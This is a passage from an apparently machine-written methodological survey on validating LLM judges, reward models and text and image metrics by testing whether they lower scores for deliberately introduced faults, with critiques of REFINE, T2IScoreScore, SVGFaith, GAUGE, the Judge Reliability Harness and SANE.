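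| Reference supplied | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

A good judge has low figures for faults and high figures for harmless edits. According to the paper, judges missed over half of the faults on average, and simple prompts worked better than detailed ones for judging single answers.

The controls cast doubt on the second conclusion. With an explanation but no rubric, the judge changed its score for 46 per cent of factual faults, but also for 29 per cent of harmless edits, a gap of 17 points. With a rubric, the figures were 27 and 4 per cent, a gap of 23 points. The gap was also larger with the rubric for instruction following and reasoning, but slightly smaller for long-form writing. The rubric prompt used a scale of only 1 to 3, which makes ties more likely for both faults and harmless edits.

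Llama-3-70B-Instruct shows the same problem more clearly. With a reference, it marked down almost everything, giving a perfect score to only 13 per cent of the harmless edits and to at most 5 per cent of the faulty answers in any of the four groups. The figure for faulty answers alone would therefore overstate how well it detects faults.

Another weakness of the single-answer measure is that it counts a miss only when the score stays the same, so a faulty answer that scored higher than the original would count as a detection. Recording rises and falls separately would avoid this. The judges are also well out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

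### Faults in the work of clinical agents

Ghafouri applied the method to whole trajectories. The study started from 193 verified trajectories and made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight types of error, such as a wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty versions separately, along with 60 controls. The measure, called paired discrimination, is

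$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $b_{10}$ counts the pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty version, and $b_{01}$ counts those in which it flagged only the correct one. A judge that flags everything detects every fault but has a $\Delta$ of zero.

Judges that saw only the final answer came close to this. They flagged 56 per cent of correct trajectories, and for faults that left the answer unchanged, $\Delta$ was −0.01. Their detection rate alone would have made them look moderately useful. When judges saw the full trajectory, including what the record system returned, $\Delta$ rose to 0.75.

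Because each copy has one fault, the study can also measure which errors the judges miss. Discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 when the agent misreported a clinical value. Showing judges the agent's reasoning lowered $\Delta$ for these misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning sometimes repeats the false value. MedGemma, a model with medical training, was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, failing to flag four of the nine. Nine cases are too few to support a general claim about medical training, although MedGemma also had a lower overall $\Delta$ than the general-purpose model of the same size.

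The main weakness is the test items' limited resemblance to real use. All the tasks come from one simulated environment, and 32 of the 34 base trajectories with medication orders were scripts written from the benchmark's solutions rather than agent runs.

### Three ways to get a faulty version wrong

A scorer can fail to detect a fault, detect it without lowering the score, or raise the score because of it. Recording these failures separately is useful because they need different repairs.

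When a scorer misses a fault, the score stays about the same and the explanation, if there is one, does not mention the error. The scorer may lack the information it needs. For misreported clinical values, showing judges the record system's output as well as the agent's actions raised $\Delta$ by 0.64 over showing the actions alone, because the judges could compare the reported value with the real one.

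In other cases the explanation names the fault but the score doesn't reflect it. Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to search the explanations for any mention of an error in pairs where both versions received the same score. The search found some, but most of the faults remained undetected. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. More information would probably not help in such cases, since the judge already has it. Clearer instructions about what to penalise, or a finer scale, might help. In FBI, widening the scale from three grades to five improved detection slightly.

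A judge's explanation is only partial evidence of which faults it detected, because a judge can detect a fault without mentioning it. Most reward models give no explanation, so their scores alone cannot show whether a model missed a fault or detected it without lowering the score.

A scorer used in training fails most seriously when a fault raises the score, because training would then encourage the fault. He et al. found a clear case in BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference. When they cut off the ends of news summaries, precision (how closely the remaining text matches the reference) went up. They suggest this is because different summaries of a story overlap more at the start than at the end. Recall (how well the summary covers the reference) went down, but the combined score did not fall as it should have.

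*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for LLM judges that compare a text with a reference. The researchers damaged texts in six ways, including deleting every other sentence and reversing the overall verdict of a review. This made 37 tests across seven datasets, and a metric passed a test if its average score fell significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only four, all on "surface reports", which are new texts that a language model writes from limited information, such as an article's headline and first paragraph. Sonnet scored these above the originals by 0.28 standard deviations on a set of news summaries, and by 0.69 and 1.18 on two sets of answers to questions. GPT-5-mini also scored them significantly higher than the originals on both sets of answers.

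These rises are weaker evidence of a defect than they seem. A surface report is a complete rewrite by Claude Haiku 4.5, so it differs from the original in far more than one fault. For the question-answering sets, Haiku was given only the question, so the "damaged" text was a fresh answer from a capable model and may well have been better than the original. For news, it was given the first paragraph, which usually contains the main points. The judges may have rewarded fluency over substance, but a monotonicity test requires each surface report to be worse than the original, and nobody established that.

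### Length, fluency and signs of editing

Edits can also change the score through side effects. Adding a false sentence makes an answer longer, and some judges reward length. Xu and colleagues appended the same empty filler sentences to texts, and each of the four LLM judges they tested gave significantly higher scores to padded reviews in at least one of three peer-review datasets. The added length could therefore cancel the penalty for a false sentence. Deleting a fact shortens the answer, so a scorer that only penalizes short answers will appear to detect the omission.

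Changes in fluency can make an evaluator look better or worse at detecting a fault than it is. One template by Sai and colleagues tests whether a metric detects missing content in image captions by turning "A small boy playing with a red ball" into "A small playing with a red". A metric that checks only grammar would lower its score and appear to pass. A language model used to insert the fault may also polish the surrounding text. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting reviews without adding facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.25 standard deviations on one dataset, which could be enough to hide the penalty for a small error.

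Edits may also leave visible traces, such as a gap in a numbered list or one sentence in a different style. The scorer may then respond to these traces instead of the fault. Reading the altered version without the original beside it is an easy way to find them.

The general remedy is a control edit that has the same side effects but introduces no fault. It should be about the same size as the faulty edit, in a similar place and made by the same method. When testing factual accuracy, the control for an added false sentence is an added true sentence of the same length. If the faulty edit deletes a fact, the control deletes a repeated mention of a fact. If a language model rewrites the whole answer to insert the fault, it should also rewrite the whole answer for the control.

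Existing controls match the faults only loosely. Some controls in FBI paraphrase entire answers, while many of its faults change a word or two, so the gaps calculated above are rough. Ghafouri's controls reorder the fields of a request or add a trailing zero to a number. These match a changed dose well, but not a skipped laboratory check, which removes a whole step. A closer control for the skipped check would remove a redundant step.

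The choice of measure matters as well. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, present a method for building evaluators from fewer than 100 items of human feedback, and test the results with two measures. Sensitivity is the share of worse versions that score strictly below the original. Stability is 1 minus the average absolute change in score when an edit, such as a rephrasing or a synonym, should preserve quality:

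$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s_{\text{orig}}^{(i)} - s_{\text{same}}^{(i)}\big|$$

Their evaluators had a sensitivity of 81.0 to 97.8 per cent, depending on the dataset, and were more stable than a random baseline.

The two measures can still miss the fault that controls are supposed to reveal, because sensitivity counts drops of any size while stability averages their size. A scorer that took off 0.01 for every edit would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a stability of 0.99. Counting drops in the same way for both kinds of edit solves this. If $y'$ is the faulty version of $y$ and $y^{c}$ is the control, the tester can report

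$$\Pr\big(s(x,y') < s(x,y)\big) - \Pr\big(s(x,y^{c}) < s(x,y)\big),$$

which is zero for that scorer.

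## Building series with several levels of quality

A pair of outputs shows whether a scorer lowers its score for one fault. A graded series has three or more versions of an output in known order of quality, so it also shows whether the score falls at every step, where it stops falling, and how small a difference the scorer can detect. The Apollo answers A0 to A3 form such a series. Both scorers would pass a test that compared only A0 with A3, but the versions in between show that the reward model's score rises at the second error and the judge's score stays the same at the first.

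Where a failure occurs on the scale matters because different uses depend on different parts of it. In best-of-N selection, a judge that gives A0 and A1 the same score may pick the answer with the wrong year. Reinforcement learning often starts from poor answers, and a scorer that gives the same low score to answers with three and six errors doesn't reward removing half of the six.

As with a single pair, a flat step does not prove that the scorer missed the fault. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an LLM judge audited research records with planted faults. It flagged one type of fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but its scores did not fall as far as the rubric required.

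### Choosing the steps

The safest way to extend a pair into a series is to keep every earlier fault and add one each time, which puts all the versions in order of quality. Replacing one kind of fault with another is riskier, since people and models disagree about which kinds are worse. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compares human and LLM ratings of the same 64 items. In its multimodal condition, people rated items with a colour error about 20 points lower than items with an age error. GPT-4o's ratings for the two differed by only 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

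A tester can also define levels with descriptions such as "minor" and "moderate", but readers may not be able to tell many such levels apart. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses nine severity levels, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. In its pilot study, a human rater reliably distinguished only six of them. The rater seldom used the half-point levels, and LLM judges used them even less. Defining levels by the number of added errors avoids this problem.

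### REFINE

IBM Research developed REFINE to choose among LLM judges of computer code. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to three tasks involving the programming language COBOL. For each input, REFINE builds three outputs of decreasing quality, $O_1$, $O_2$ and $O_3$, and measures how often a judge scores them in that order. The researchers degraded the outputs differently for each task.

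| Task | Source of the lower levels | Inputs | Series kept after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate COBOL into Java | Weaker models | 241 | 174 |
| Summarise COBOL, round 1 | DeQrease, larger gaps | 285 | 147 |
| Summarise COBOL, round 2 | DeQrease, smaller gaps | 285 | 138 |
| Write COBOL from instructions | Injected errors | 300 | 234 |

Three Llama 3 models, with 70, 3 and 1 billion parameters, translated the same program. Fandina and colleagues count it as an advantage that the translations contain errors models really make. But the three translations are separate attempts, so the smallest model's is not guaranteed to be the worst.

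DeQrease is a decoder, a procedure that picks each token as a model writes. Most decoders favour the most probable tokens. DeQrease takes the $k$ most probable tokens and shifts probability towards the lower-ranked ones, so the text stays fairly coherent but drifts into mistakes. It starts by copying the opening of the good summary, and copying less gives a worse result. In round 1, the copied opening was 70 per cent of the good summary's length for $O_2$ and 40 per cent for $O_3$. In one example, $O_2$ ends with general remarks about COBOL, while $O_3$ soon misdescribes what the program does.

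This method gives fine control over quality, but it ties the amount of damage to its position. The damage in $O_2$ comes only near the end, while in $O_3$ it starts before the middle. A judge that handles the ends of long texts badly might therefore miss the first step and catch the second only because of where the damage is. The damaged part also comes from a different model than the opening, so a judge might react to the change in style.

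For the COBOL writing task, a language model made $O_2$ by inserting two syntax or logical errors into working code, for example by misspelling the command PERFORM. It then made $O_3$ by changing half of the names in $O_2$. Since $O_3$ keeps the earlier errors, it should be worse than $O_2$, provided that the new names do harm. But if the model renamed a variable everywhere it appears, the program would behave exactly as before.

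Fandina and colleagues then filtered the series with two LLM evaluators. One scored how well the output matched the input, and the other how well the input could be reconstructed from the output, both on a scale of about 0 to 100. They averaged the two scores and kept a series only if the average never rose at any step from $O_1$ to $O_3$. This removed 22 to 52 per cent of the series, depending on the task and round. The evaluators probably misjudged some series that were in the right order, especially as the filter used models that were also candidate judges.

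The remaining series went to the judges. For an input $x$ with $k$ versions, a judge's alignment is the share of pairs that it puts in strictly the right order:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{1 \le u < v \le k} \mathbb{I}\big[s(x,o_u) > s(x,o_v)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, $o_u$ is a better version than $o_v$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The alignment score is the average of $\alpha(x)$ over all inputs. A judge that gives everything the same score gets 0, and one that assigns different scores at random gets about 0.5. The filter accepts ties but this formula gives no credit for them, so a judge can lose credit for a tie that was also in the filter's scores. Such ties are probably rare with averages of two 100-point scores.

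In the Apollo series, the reward model and the judge each order five of the six pairs correctly, so both have an alignment of 0.83. This figure does not show that one has an inversion and the other a tie. Easy comparisons also make up more of the alignment as a series gets longer. A judge that scored six levels as 9, 9, 6, 6, 3 and 3 would fail at three of the five steps and still have an alignment of 0.8. A tester should therefore report the result for each step as well as the alignment.

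### How small a difference the scorer can detect

REFINE probes a judge's limits by repeating the test with smaller gaps in quality. Fandina and colleagues started with 12 configurations, six models with two prompts each, all scoring from 1 to 7. Round 1 of the summary task eliminated four but left the rest close together. For round 2, DeQrease copied more of the good summary, 80 per cent for $O_2$ and 60 per cent for $O_3$. On the filter's scale, the average gap between $O_1$ and $O_2$ shrank from 11.8 to 7.3 points, and the gap between $O_2$ and $O_3$ from 18.4 to 13.0.

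The three best configurations from round 1 all did worse on the smaller gaps. The researchers rewrote the prompts based on the judges' failures, and two of the three improved. They measured the improvement on the same round 2 series, so some of it may come from fitting the prompts to known failures.

On the other tasks, one round was enough to identify weak judges but not the best one. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters failed all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder, a programming model that is generally strong at code, did surprisingly badly on summaries and translation. IBM reports that the whole process raised alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some coding tasks. The ranking matters less than the method because all six models are now old.

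LLM judges of AI agents also become less reliable when the agents are close in quality. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested LLM judges on 25 agent configurations, most of them doing simulated customer service, where an automatic check shows whether the agent completed the task. The main judge preferred the worse agent in 31 per cent of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 0.1, and in under 1 per cent of pairs with larger differences. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure is wide, at about 12 to 50 per cent, but even its lower end is far above the rate for larger differences.

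The same study degraded a single agent to three levels of quality, for example by limiting how many steps it could take. The success rate fell from 0.66 at the top level to 0.05 at the bottom, while the judge's average score, rescaled to 0–1, fell only from 0.54 to 0.21. The judge ranked the levels correctly but greatly overrated the agent at the bottom level, which could therefore still meet a fixed pass mark.

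### Error graphs

Outputs can't always be ranked in a single order of quality. If a prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one image might leave out the fruit and another might show a blue shirt, and neither error includes the other. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) uses error graphs to handle such cases in its benchmark, T2IScoreScore, which tests metrics that score how well an image matches its prompt.

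Each graph belongs to one prompt. Each node holds images with the same errors, and each arrow leads to a node with an additional error. In the example, the starting node holds the correct images. Arrows lead from it to images without fruit and to images with a blue shirt, and from each of these to images with both errors. A walk follows the arrows from the starting node, so this graph has two walks, each with three levels. The benchmark does not rank images without fruit against images with a blue shirt.

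Saxon and colleagues calculate three measures from these walks.

The ordering score is Spearman's rank correlation between the number of errors and the metric's score, averaged over walks. It is a percentage, and higher values are better. A metric that gives every image on a walk the same score gets 0 for that walk.

The separation score measures how far the scores in neighbouring nodes overlap. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

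$$D = \sup_t \big|F_i(t) - F_{i+1}(t)\big|,$$

where $F_i(t)$ is the share of images in node $i$ with a score of at most $t$. If the two sets of scores do not overlap at all, $D$ is 1.

The third measure subtracts the next node's average score from each node's average and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the metric's scores. This gives the size of each step relative to the metric's usual range.

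The separation score ignores direction, so it does not test monotonicity. A metric that always scored images without fruit above correct ones would separate them perfectly. Small nodes also inflate the score. If two nodes have one image each, any difference in score gives a $D$ of 1. The benchmark has only 3.4 images per node on average, which may help explain why CLIPScore, a simple metric described below, has a separation score of 90.7 but an ordering score of 71.4. The ordering score is also flawed, because it penalises small differences in score between images with the same number of errors.

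The benchmark has 165 graphs and about 2,800 images, and three people checked each graph. The researchers built the graphs in three ways:

- For synthetic graphs, they removed details from a prompt, wrote a new prompt for each node and generated the images. "A Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear" became "a Christmas tree with lights", for example.
- For natural graphs, they collected related stock photographs, arranged them by their differences, and wrote a prompt that fitted the first node.
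- For real-error graphs, they generated many images from one prompt, recorded the mistakes in each, and arranged the images by those mistakes.

Only the real-error graphs contain mistakes that an image generator made when given the prompt. The table gives ordering scores for four of the metrics. CLIPScore compares numerical representations of the prompt and the image. TIFA and DSG turn the prompt into questions, which a vision-language model such as InstructBLIP or GPT-4V answers from the image.

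| Metric | Synthetic | Natural | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 |
| DSG with InstructBLIP | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

DSG with InstructBLIP had the best score of any metric on synthetic graphs, 10 points ahead of CLIPScore, but on real errors it fell to 62.0, 7 points behind CLIPScore. A developer who tested only on synthetic graphs would have chosen DSG, the worse of the two on real errors. The average across all metrics was 70 on synthetic graphs, 55 on natural ones and 56 on real errors. Researchers chose the faults in the natural graphs too, yet those graphs were about as hard as the real errors, so realism probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Saxon and colleagues suspect that the faults in the synthetic graphs were more obvious.

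### More recent results on constructed and real outputs

T2IScoreScore dates from 2024, and much stronger vision-language models have since replaced the ones it tested. *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models, using pairs instead of graphs. It tests scorers of SVG images, which are drawings stored as code. One set has 1,842 constructed pairs, half with two images for one prompt and half with two descriptions of one image. The other set has 1,327 pairs of real outputs from six generators, and people ranked the outputs by how well they matched the prompt.

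An LLM judge built on Qwen3.5-122B ordered 90.2 per cent of the constructed image pairs correctly, but only 75.4 per cent of the real ones. A version of CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, did better on real pairs (76.9 per cent) than on constructed ones (66.0 per cent). One likely reason is that many constructed pairs isolate something CLIP handles badly, such as spatial relations, on which it did worse than chance. Real outputs differ in many ways at once, which gives CLIP more information to use.

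Most of the judge's failures on real outputs were ties. It gave both images the same rating in 17.9 per cent of pairs and rated the worse one higher in 6.7 per cent. Its five-grade scale made ties likely. The researchers also chose many close pairs for the real set, so the drop is partly due to harder pairs and not only to the outputs being real. The gap between constructed and real outputs has not disappeared with better models, but scorers differ in which kind they judge more accurately.

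### Damage levels in place of human ratings

Researchers usually validate a text metric by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026), a language model rewrites a correct text at six levels of damage, from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (severe hallucination), and the requested level replaces the human rating as the measure of quality.

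For each metric $i$, they compute two Spearman correlations. One, $r^i_{\text{syn}}$, is between the metric's scores and the damage levels, with the sign reversed so that less damage counts as better. The other, $r^i_{\text{hum}}$, is between its scores and human ratings of ordinary outputs. They then correlate the two lists across all $n$ metrics:

$$MC = \rho\big((r^1_{\text{hum}},\dots,r^n_{\text{hum}}),\;(r^1_{\text{syn}},\dots,r^n_{\text{syn}})\big)$$

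If this "meta-correlation" is 1, damage levels rank the metrics exactly as human ratings do.

Eigler and colleagues generated the damaged texts with three language models and two prompt styles. On questions about regional knowledge, the meta-correlation was between 0.77 and 0.96 for Czech and Slovak, and between 0.61 and 0.82 for Ukrainian. For news summaries, it reached 0.83 with one generating model but was only 0.04 with another. For translation from English to Czech, it never exceeded 0.5. For translation from Czech to Ukrainian, it was between 0.79 and 0.95, but partly because the usual version of the metric ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters and so did badly by either standard.

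The high figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the comparison covers 28 configurations of only seven basic metrics, and versions of the same metric tend to do well or badly together. Still, for question answering, a developer could use the method to make a first choice of metric without collecting new human ratings. The evidence does not support using it this way for summaries or most translation tasks.

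Even when the ranking of metrics is good, an individual metric may also respond differently to damage than to real errors. BLEU computed with sequences of up to four words had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings on the original Czech answers, but its correlation with damage levels was between −0.30 and 0.03. Level 0 is probably the cause, because it is a paraphrase, which can share fewer exact phrases with the original than a copy with one wrong fact does.

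These correlations cannot replace a check of each series, because they pool all the texts. Suppose a metric scores three versions of one text at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three versions of another at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Its score falls at every step, yet the pooled correlation is only about 0.48, because the two texts start from different scores. The method also doesn't check whether a text requested at level 3 really is worse than the one requested at level 2.

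### Steps of different sizes

Some faults lower a score much more than others. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged five passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell in six ways. DeepSeek R1 scored all the versions out of 10 in five runs, and Qwen QwQ scored them once.

| Damage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, Qwen QwQ |
|---|---|---|
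| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Flatter rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Scores from both models fell far less when vocabulary was damaged than when voice was damaged, although DeepSeek's written reasoning often praised precise word choice. The effects also varied by author. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4.

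The study cannot show that the models undervalue vocabulary. It has no human ratings for comparison, and replacing "spiteful" with "mean" may only slightly worsen otherwise excellent prose. DeepSeek had also recognised most of the famous literary texts in an earlier part of the study, so an author's reputation may have kept some scores high.

For a monotonicity test, the only firm rankings put the original above each version with a single kind of damage, and each of those above the version with all of them. The versions with a single kind of damage can't be ranked against each other. DeepSeek's averages follow this order, but QwQ's do not. With QwQ, the generic voice alone lowered the average by 4.50 points, and all the damage together lowered it by only 3.80. This apparent inversion is weak evidence because it comes from one run, and the voice average leaves out Fitzgerald because of a connection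 error.

DeepSeek's losses for the five single kinds of damage add up to about 8.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the combined version. Moëll attributes this to a floor on quality scores. Some of the kinds also overlap. Flattening the rhythm and simplifying the structure both break up long sentences, so adding their losses counts some damage twice. Under either explanation, the steps in a series may be unequal, and a small step is not a failure if the score still falls.

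### Synthetic degradation and natural errors

With synthetic degradation, a tester can easily make thousands of series for any prompt, choose the size of the steps, and know which fault each version contains, so a failure points to a likely cause. The intended order is less reliable than it seems when a language model writes the worse versions. REFINE's filter removed some series, and human reviewers of SVGFaith rejected about a fifth of the constructed pairs they examined, although those pairs had already passed two automatic checks.

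Natural errors are more realistic than synthetic faults, and a scorer can do well on synthetic faults for reasons that do not apply to natural errors. For example, Bodhwani and colleagues tested a very simple signal, whether the conversation reached its end. On the agent they had degraded on purpose, this signal's correlation with task success was 0.87, slightly higher than the LLM judge's 0.80. On the 25 ordinary configurations, it fell to 0.51, while the judge's correlation was 0.94. Their degradation mostly cut conversations short, but only 3.5 per cent of the ordinary agents' failures were of that kind.

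Outputs with natural errors are difficult to order by quality. In SVGFaith, individual annotators agreed with the final labels on real outputs 87.5 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues corrected 12 labels and removed 25 pairs after reviewing cases in which several metrics disagreed with the majority vote.

Synthetic series are therefore better for finding which faults a scorer misses and how small a fault it can detect. Natural errors should count for more when choosing between scorers, because scorers ranked differently on synthetic and natural errors in T2IScoreScore, SVGFaith and GAUGE.

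The real-error graphs of Saxon and colleagues use natural errors but still get their order from inclusion. A tester could do the same with text by collecting answers to the Apollo prompt, listing the errors in each, and comparing two answers only when one contains all of the other's errors and more. Most pairs will not meet this condition, so the tester needs many answers, and someone has to find every error in them. The answers will also differ in length and style, so the order holds only for accuracy, and the tester still needs synthetic pairs to find out why a scorer failed.

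## Generating tests from a scorer's instructions and checking their validity

Writing test recipes by hand is slow, because each new criterion needs its own recipes and someone has to check the altered texts. Two tools automate much of this work. The Judge Reliability Harness applies the same recipes to every LLM judge, while SANE has an AI agent read a scorer's instructions and write recipes for them. Both can use language models to check the test items, so the tester has to decide how much to trust a test set that no person has examined.

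### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND, an American research institute. The tool alters responses from a benchmark and counts how often a judge gives the altered versions the expected label. The table summarises the tests in RAND's *Reliability Tests*.

| Test | Change to the response | Expected result |
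|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Contradicts the original or breaks the rubric, on the same topic and with the same structure | Opposite verdict |
| Format invariance (three versions) | Adds blank lines, scattered spaces or indentation | Same score |
| Semantic paraphrase | Changes the wording but keeps the meaning | Same score |
| Verbosity bias (long and short) | Expands or condenses the text but keeps the facts | Same score |
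| Stochastic stability, answer ambiguity | None: the judge scores the same input several times | Same score |
| Synthetic ordinal | Replaces it with new responses written for each level of the scale | The intended level |
| Agent perturbation | Edits an agent's transcript so that it breaks the rubric | Fail, or a lower level |
| Agent positives | Keeps a transcript that meets the rubric, or edits one until it does | Pass |

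Only the label flip, synthetic ordinal and agent perturbation tests create differences in quality that a judge should detect. The other tests check that scores stay the same or that the judge passes good transcripts.

The synthetic ordinal test checks calibration, meaning whether a judge uses each level of the scale as the rubric intends. To produce an essay that deserves a 3 out of 6, the harness shows a language model some essays at that level and asks for a new one. A second model, the validator, grades it. If the grade is not 3, the harness tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. Unlike A0 to A3, the finished essays do not share a base item, so their order depends on the validator's grades.

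The harness counts exact matches with the intended level, which is stricter than checking the order. A judge that graded every essay one level too low would match none of them but would still rank them perfectly. In the published results for student essays, the four judges matched the intended level in 58 to 77 per cent of cases, but the rank correlations between their scores and the intended levels were 0.89 to 0.94. GPT-4o missed the intended level 23 per cent of the time and its average error was 0.23 levels, so each miss was by a single level.

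### What the harness found

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on small samples from four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains student essays graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to harmful requests, and the judges mostly give these one of two verdicts. The table shows the percentage of expected labels, averaged across the four judges.

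| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text (stochastic stability) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Scattered spaces | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indentation | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter version | 47.5 | – | 72.5 |
| Label flip | – | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Synthetic ordinal | 68.0 | – | – |

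No judge was reliable on every test. Dev and colleagues also conclude that formatting changes do more harm than changes in wording, but this is doubtful because the first row of the table shows that the judges often mislabeled even unchanged text. A low figure for blank lines may therefore only reflect errors they were already making. Compared with unchanged text, formatting did more harm than paraphrasing on HarmBench, but paraphrasing did more harm on FORTRESS. On PERSUADE, the judges did better with two of the three formatting changes than with unchanged text. These differences are also uncertain, because most tests used about ten items, so a single item moves a judge's result by about 10 points.

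The label flip results are more worrying for a monotonicity test. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the reversed label only half the time, no better than guessing between two verdicts. However, the measure doesn't require that the judge labelled the original correctly, so it doesn't show how often a judge failed to respond to the change.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains transcripts of agents asked to do harmful tasks. Three judges correctly labelled 14 of the 16 transcripts with added violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly labelled 11. Opus replaced Sonnet 4.5 here because Sonnet's written reasoning was often inconsistent with the score it returned. People reviewed the test items before the judges saw them and had to edit 14 of these 16 transcripts, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training limited the changes it would make. An automatic run would have tested the judges on the flawed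 versions.

### How SANE writes recipes

The right order depends on the criterion, which fixed recipes cannot take into account. For example, the harness's verbosity test is wrong for a scorer of concision, and its formatting tests may be wrong for a scorer of professionalism.

*SANE* therefore starts with the scorer's instructions, code, output format and some representative inputs. The agent also receives six general requirements: monotonicity, subadditivity, repeatability, robustness, dynamic range and calibration. It first lists what the scorer must be able to do, then works out how the requirements apply to each ability, and finally writes recipes and test cases. A recipe and its cases form a "test family".

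For a toxicity scorer, one ability the agent identified was recognising insults that contain no swearing. Its base text is a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood assessment programme. The altered version adds a sentence that compares a residents' association to a daycare room and recommends sending it material in very large print, with pictures. The expected relation is

$$s_{\text{aug}} \ge s_{\text{base}} - \varepsilon,$$

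where $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score of the original, $s_{\text{aug}}$ is the score with the insult, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance for noise. A high toxicity score means a worse text, so adding the insult should not lower the score.

Because this constraint is weak, a scorer that gives both texts the same score will pass. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.05 and the neutral text scores 0.02, the scorer can't fail, because the text with the insult would have to score below −0.03. The strict relation $s_{\text{aug}} > s_{\text{base}} + \varepsilon$ would test whether adding the insult raises the score by more than the tolerance. The control would add a neutral sentence of the same length instead.

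### Three conditions for a valid test case

SANE treats a test case as valid only if it meets three conditions. The recipe for the Apollo answers shows them most clearly. It replaces a correct year with a false one, which should lower the accuracy score.

- The recipe fits the criterion ($A$). This recipe fits a scorer of factual accuracy, but a scorer of concision has no reason to care which year the answer gives.
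- The text carries out the recipe ($Z$). If a language model changes "1969" to "the late 1960s", the date is vaguer but still true, so the case fails.
- The expected relation holds for this case ($I$). If the base answer already has the lowest possible score, even a correct change of year cannot lower it.

Each condition is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the case is valid if their product, $J = AZI$, is 1. For a randomly chosen recipe and case, the chain rule of probability gives

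$$\Pr(J) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z).$$

SANE's developers tested both tools on five scorers and reported each factor.

| Tool | Recipe fits | Text carries it out, if the recipe fits | Relation holds, if both are true | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 0.812 | 0.708 | 0.987 | 0.568 |
| Harness | 0.714 | 0.860 | 0.986 | 0.606 |

SANE's recipes fit the scorer more often, but nearly three in ten of the texts written for suitable recipes did not follow them. The harness's texts followed suitable recipes more often, perhaps because its recipes are simpler. Separating these factors shows a developer what to fix. These figures suggest that SANE would gain more from writing test cases that follow its recipes than from improving the recipes.

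For each suitable recipe, the developers checked ten cases, kept the family if at least six were valid, and dropped any invalid cases from the families they kept. GPT-5.2 voted three times on each condition, and the majority vote decided the result. All three votes accepted the toxicity example on every condition, so a case can pass validation and still be a weak test.

### SANE compared with the harness

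The five scorers measured faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both tools used Claude Opus 5 to generate tests from the same 1,200 examples, and no person reviewed the results. The harness applied seven recipes to each scorer, giving 35 candidate families.

| Stage | SANE | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate families | 133 | 35 |
| Families whose recipe fits the scorer | 108 | 25 |
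| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that detected a fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE produced 3.7 times as many validated families as the harness, mainly because it generated more recipes. Similar shares of candidates survived validation, at 58 per cent for SANE and 60 per cent for the harness. Among validated families, 40 per cent of SANE's and 48 per cent of the harness's detected a fault. SANE had a clearer advantage in coverage, since it reported faults in all five scorers, while the harness found none in the professionalism or toxicity scorers. SANE's lead in validated families shrinks if all ten cases must be valid, rather than a majority. SANE then has 22 validated families, 8 of which detect faults, and the harness has 14, 7 of which detect faults.

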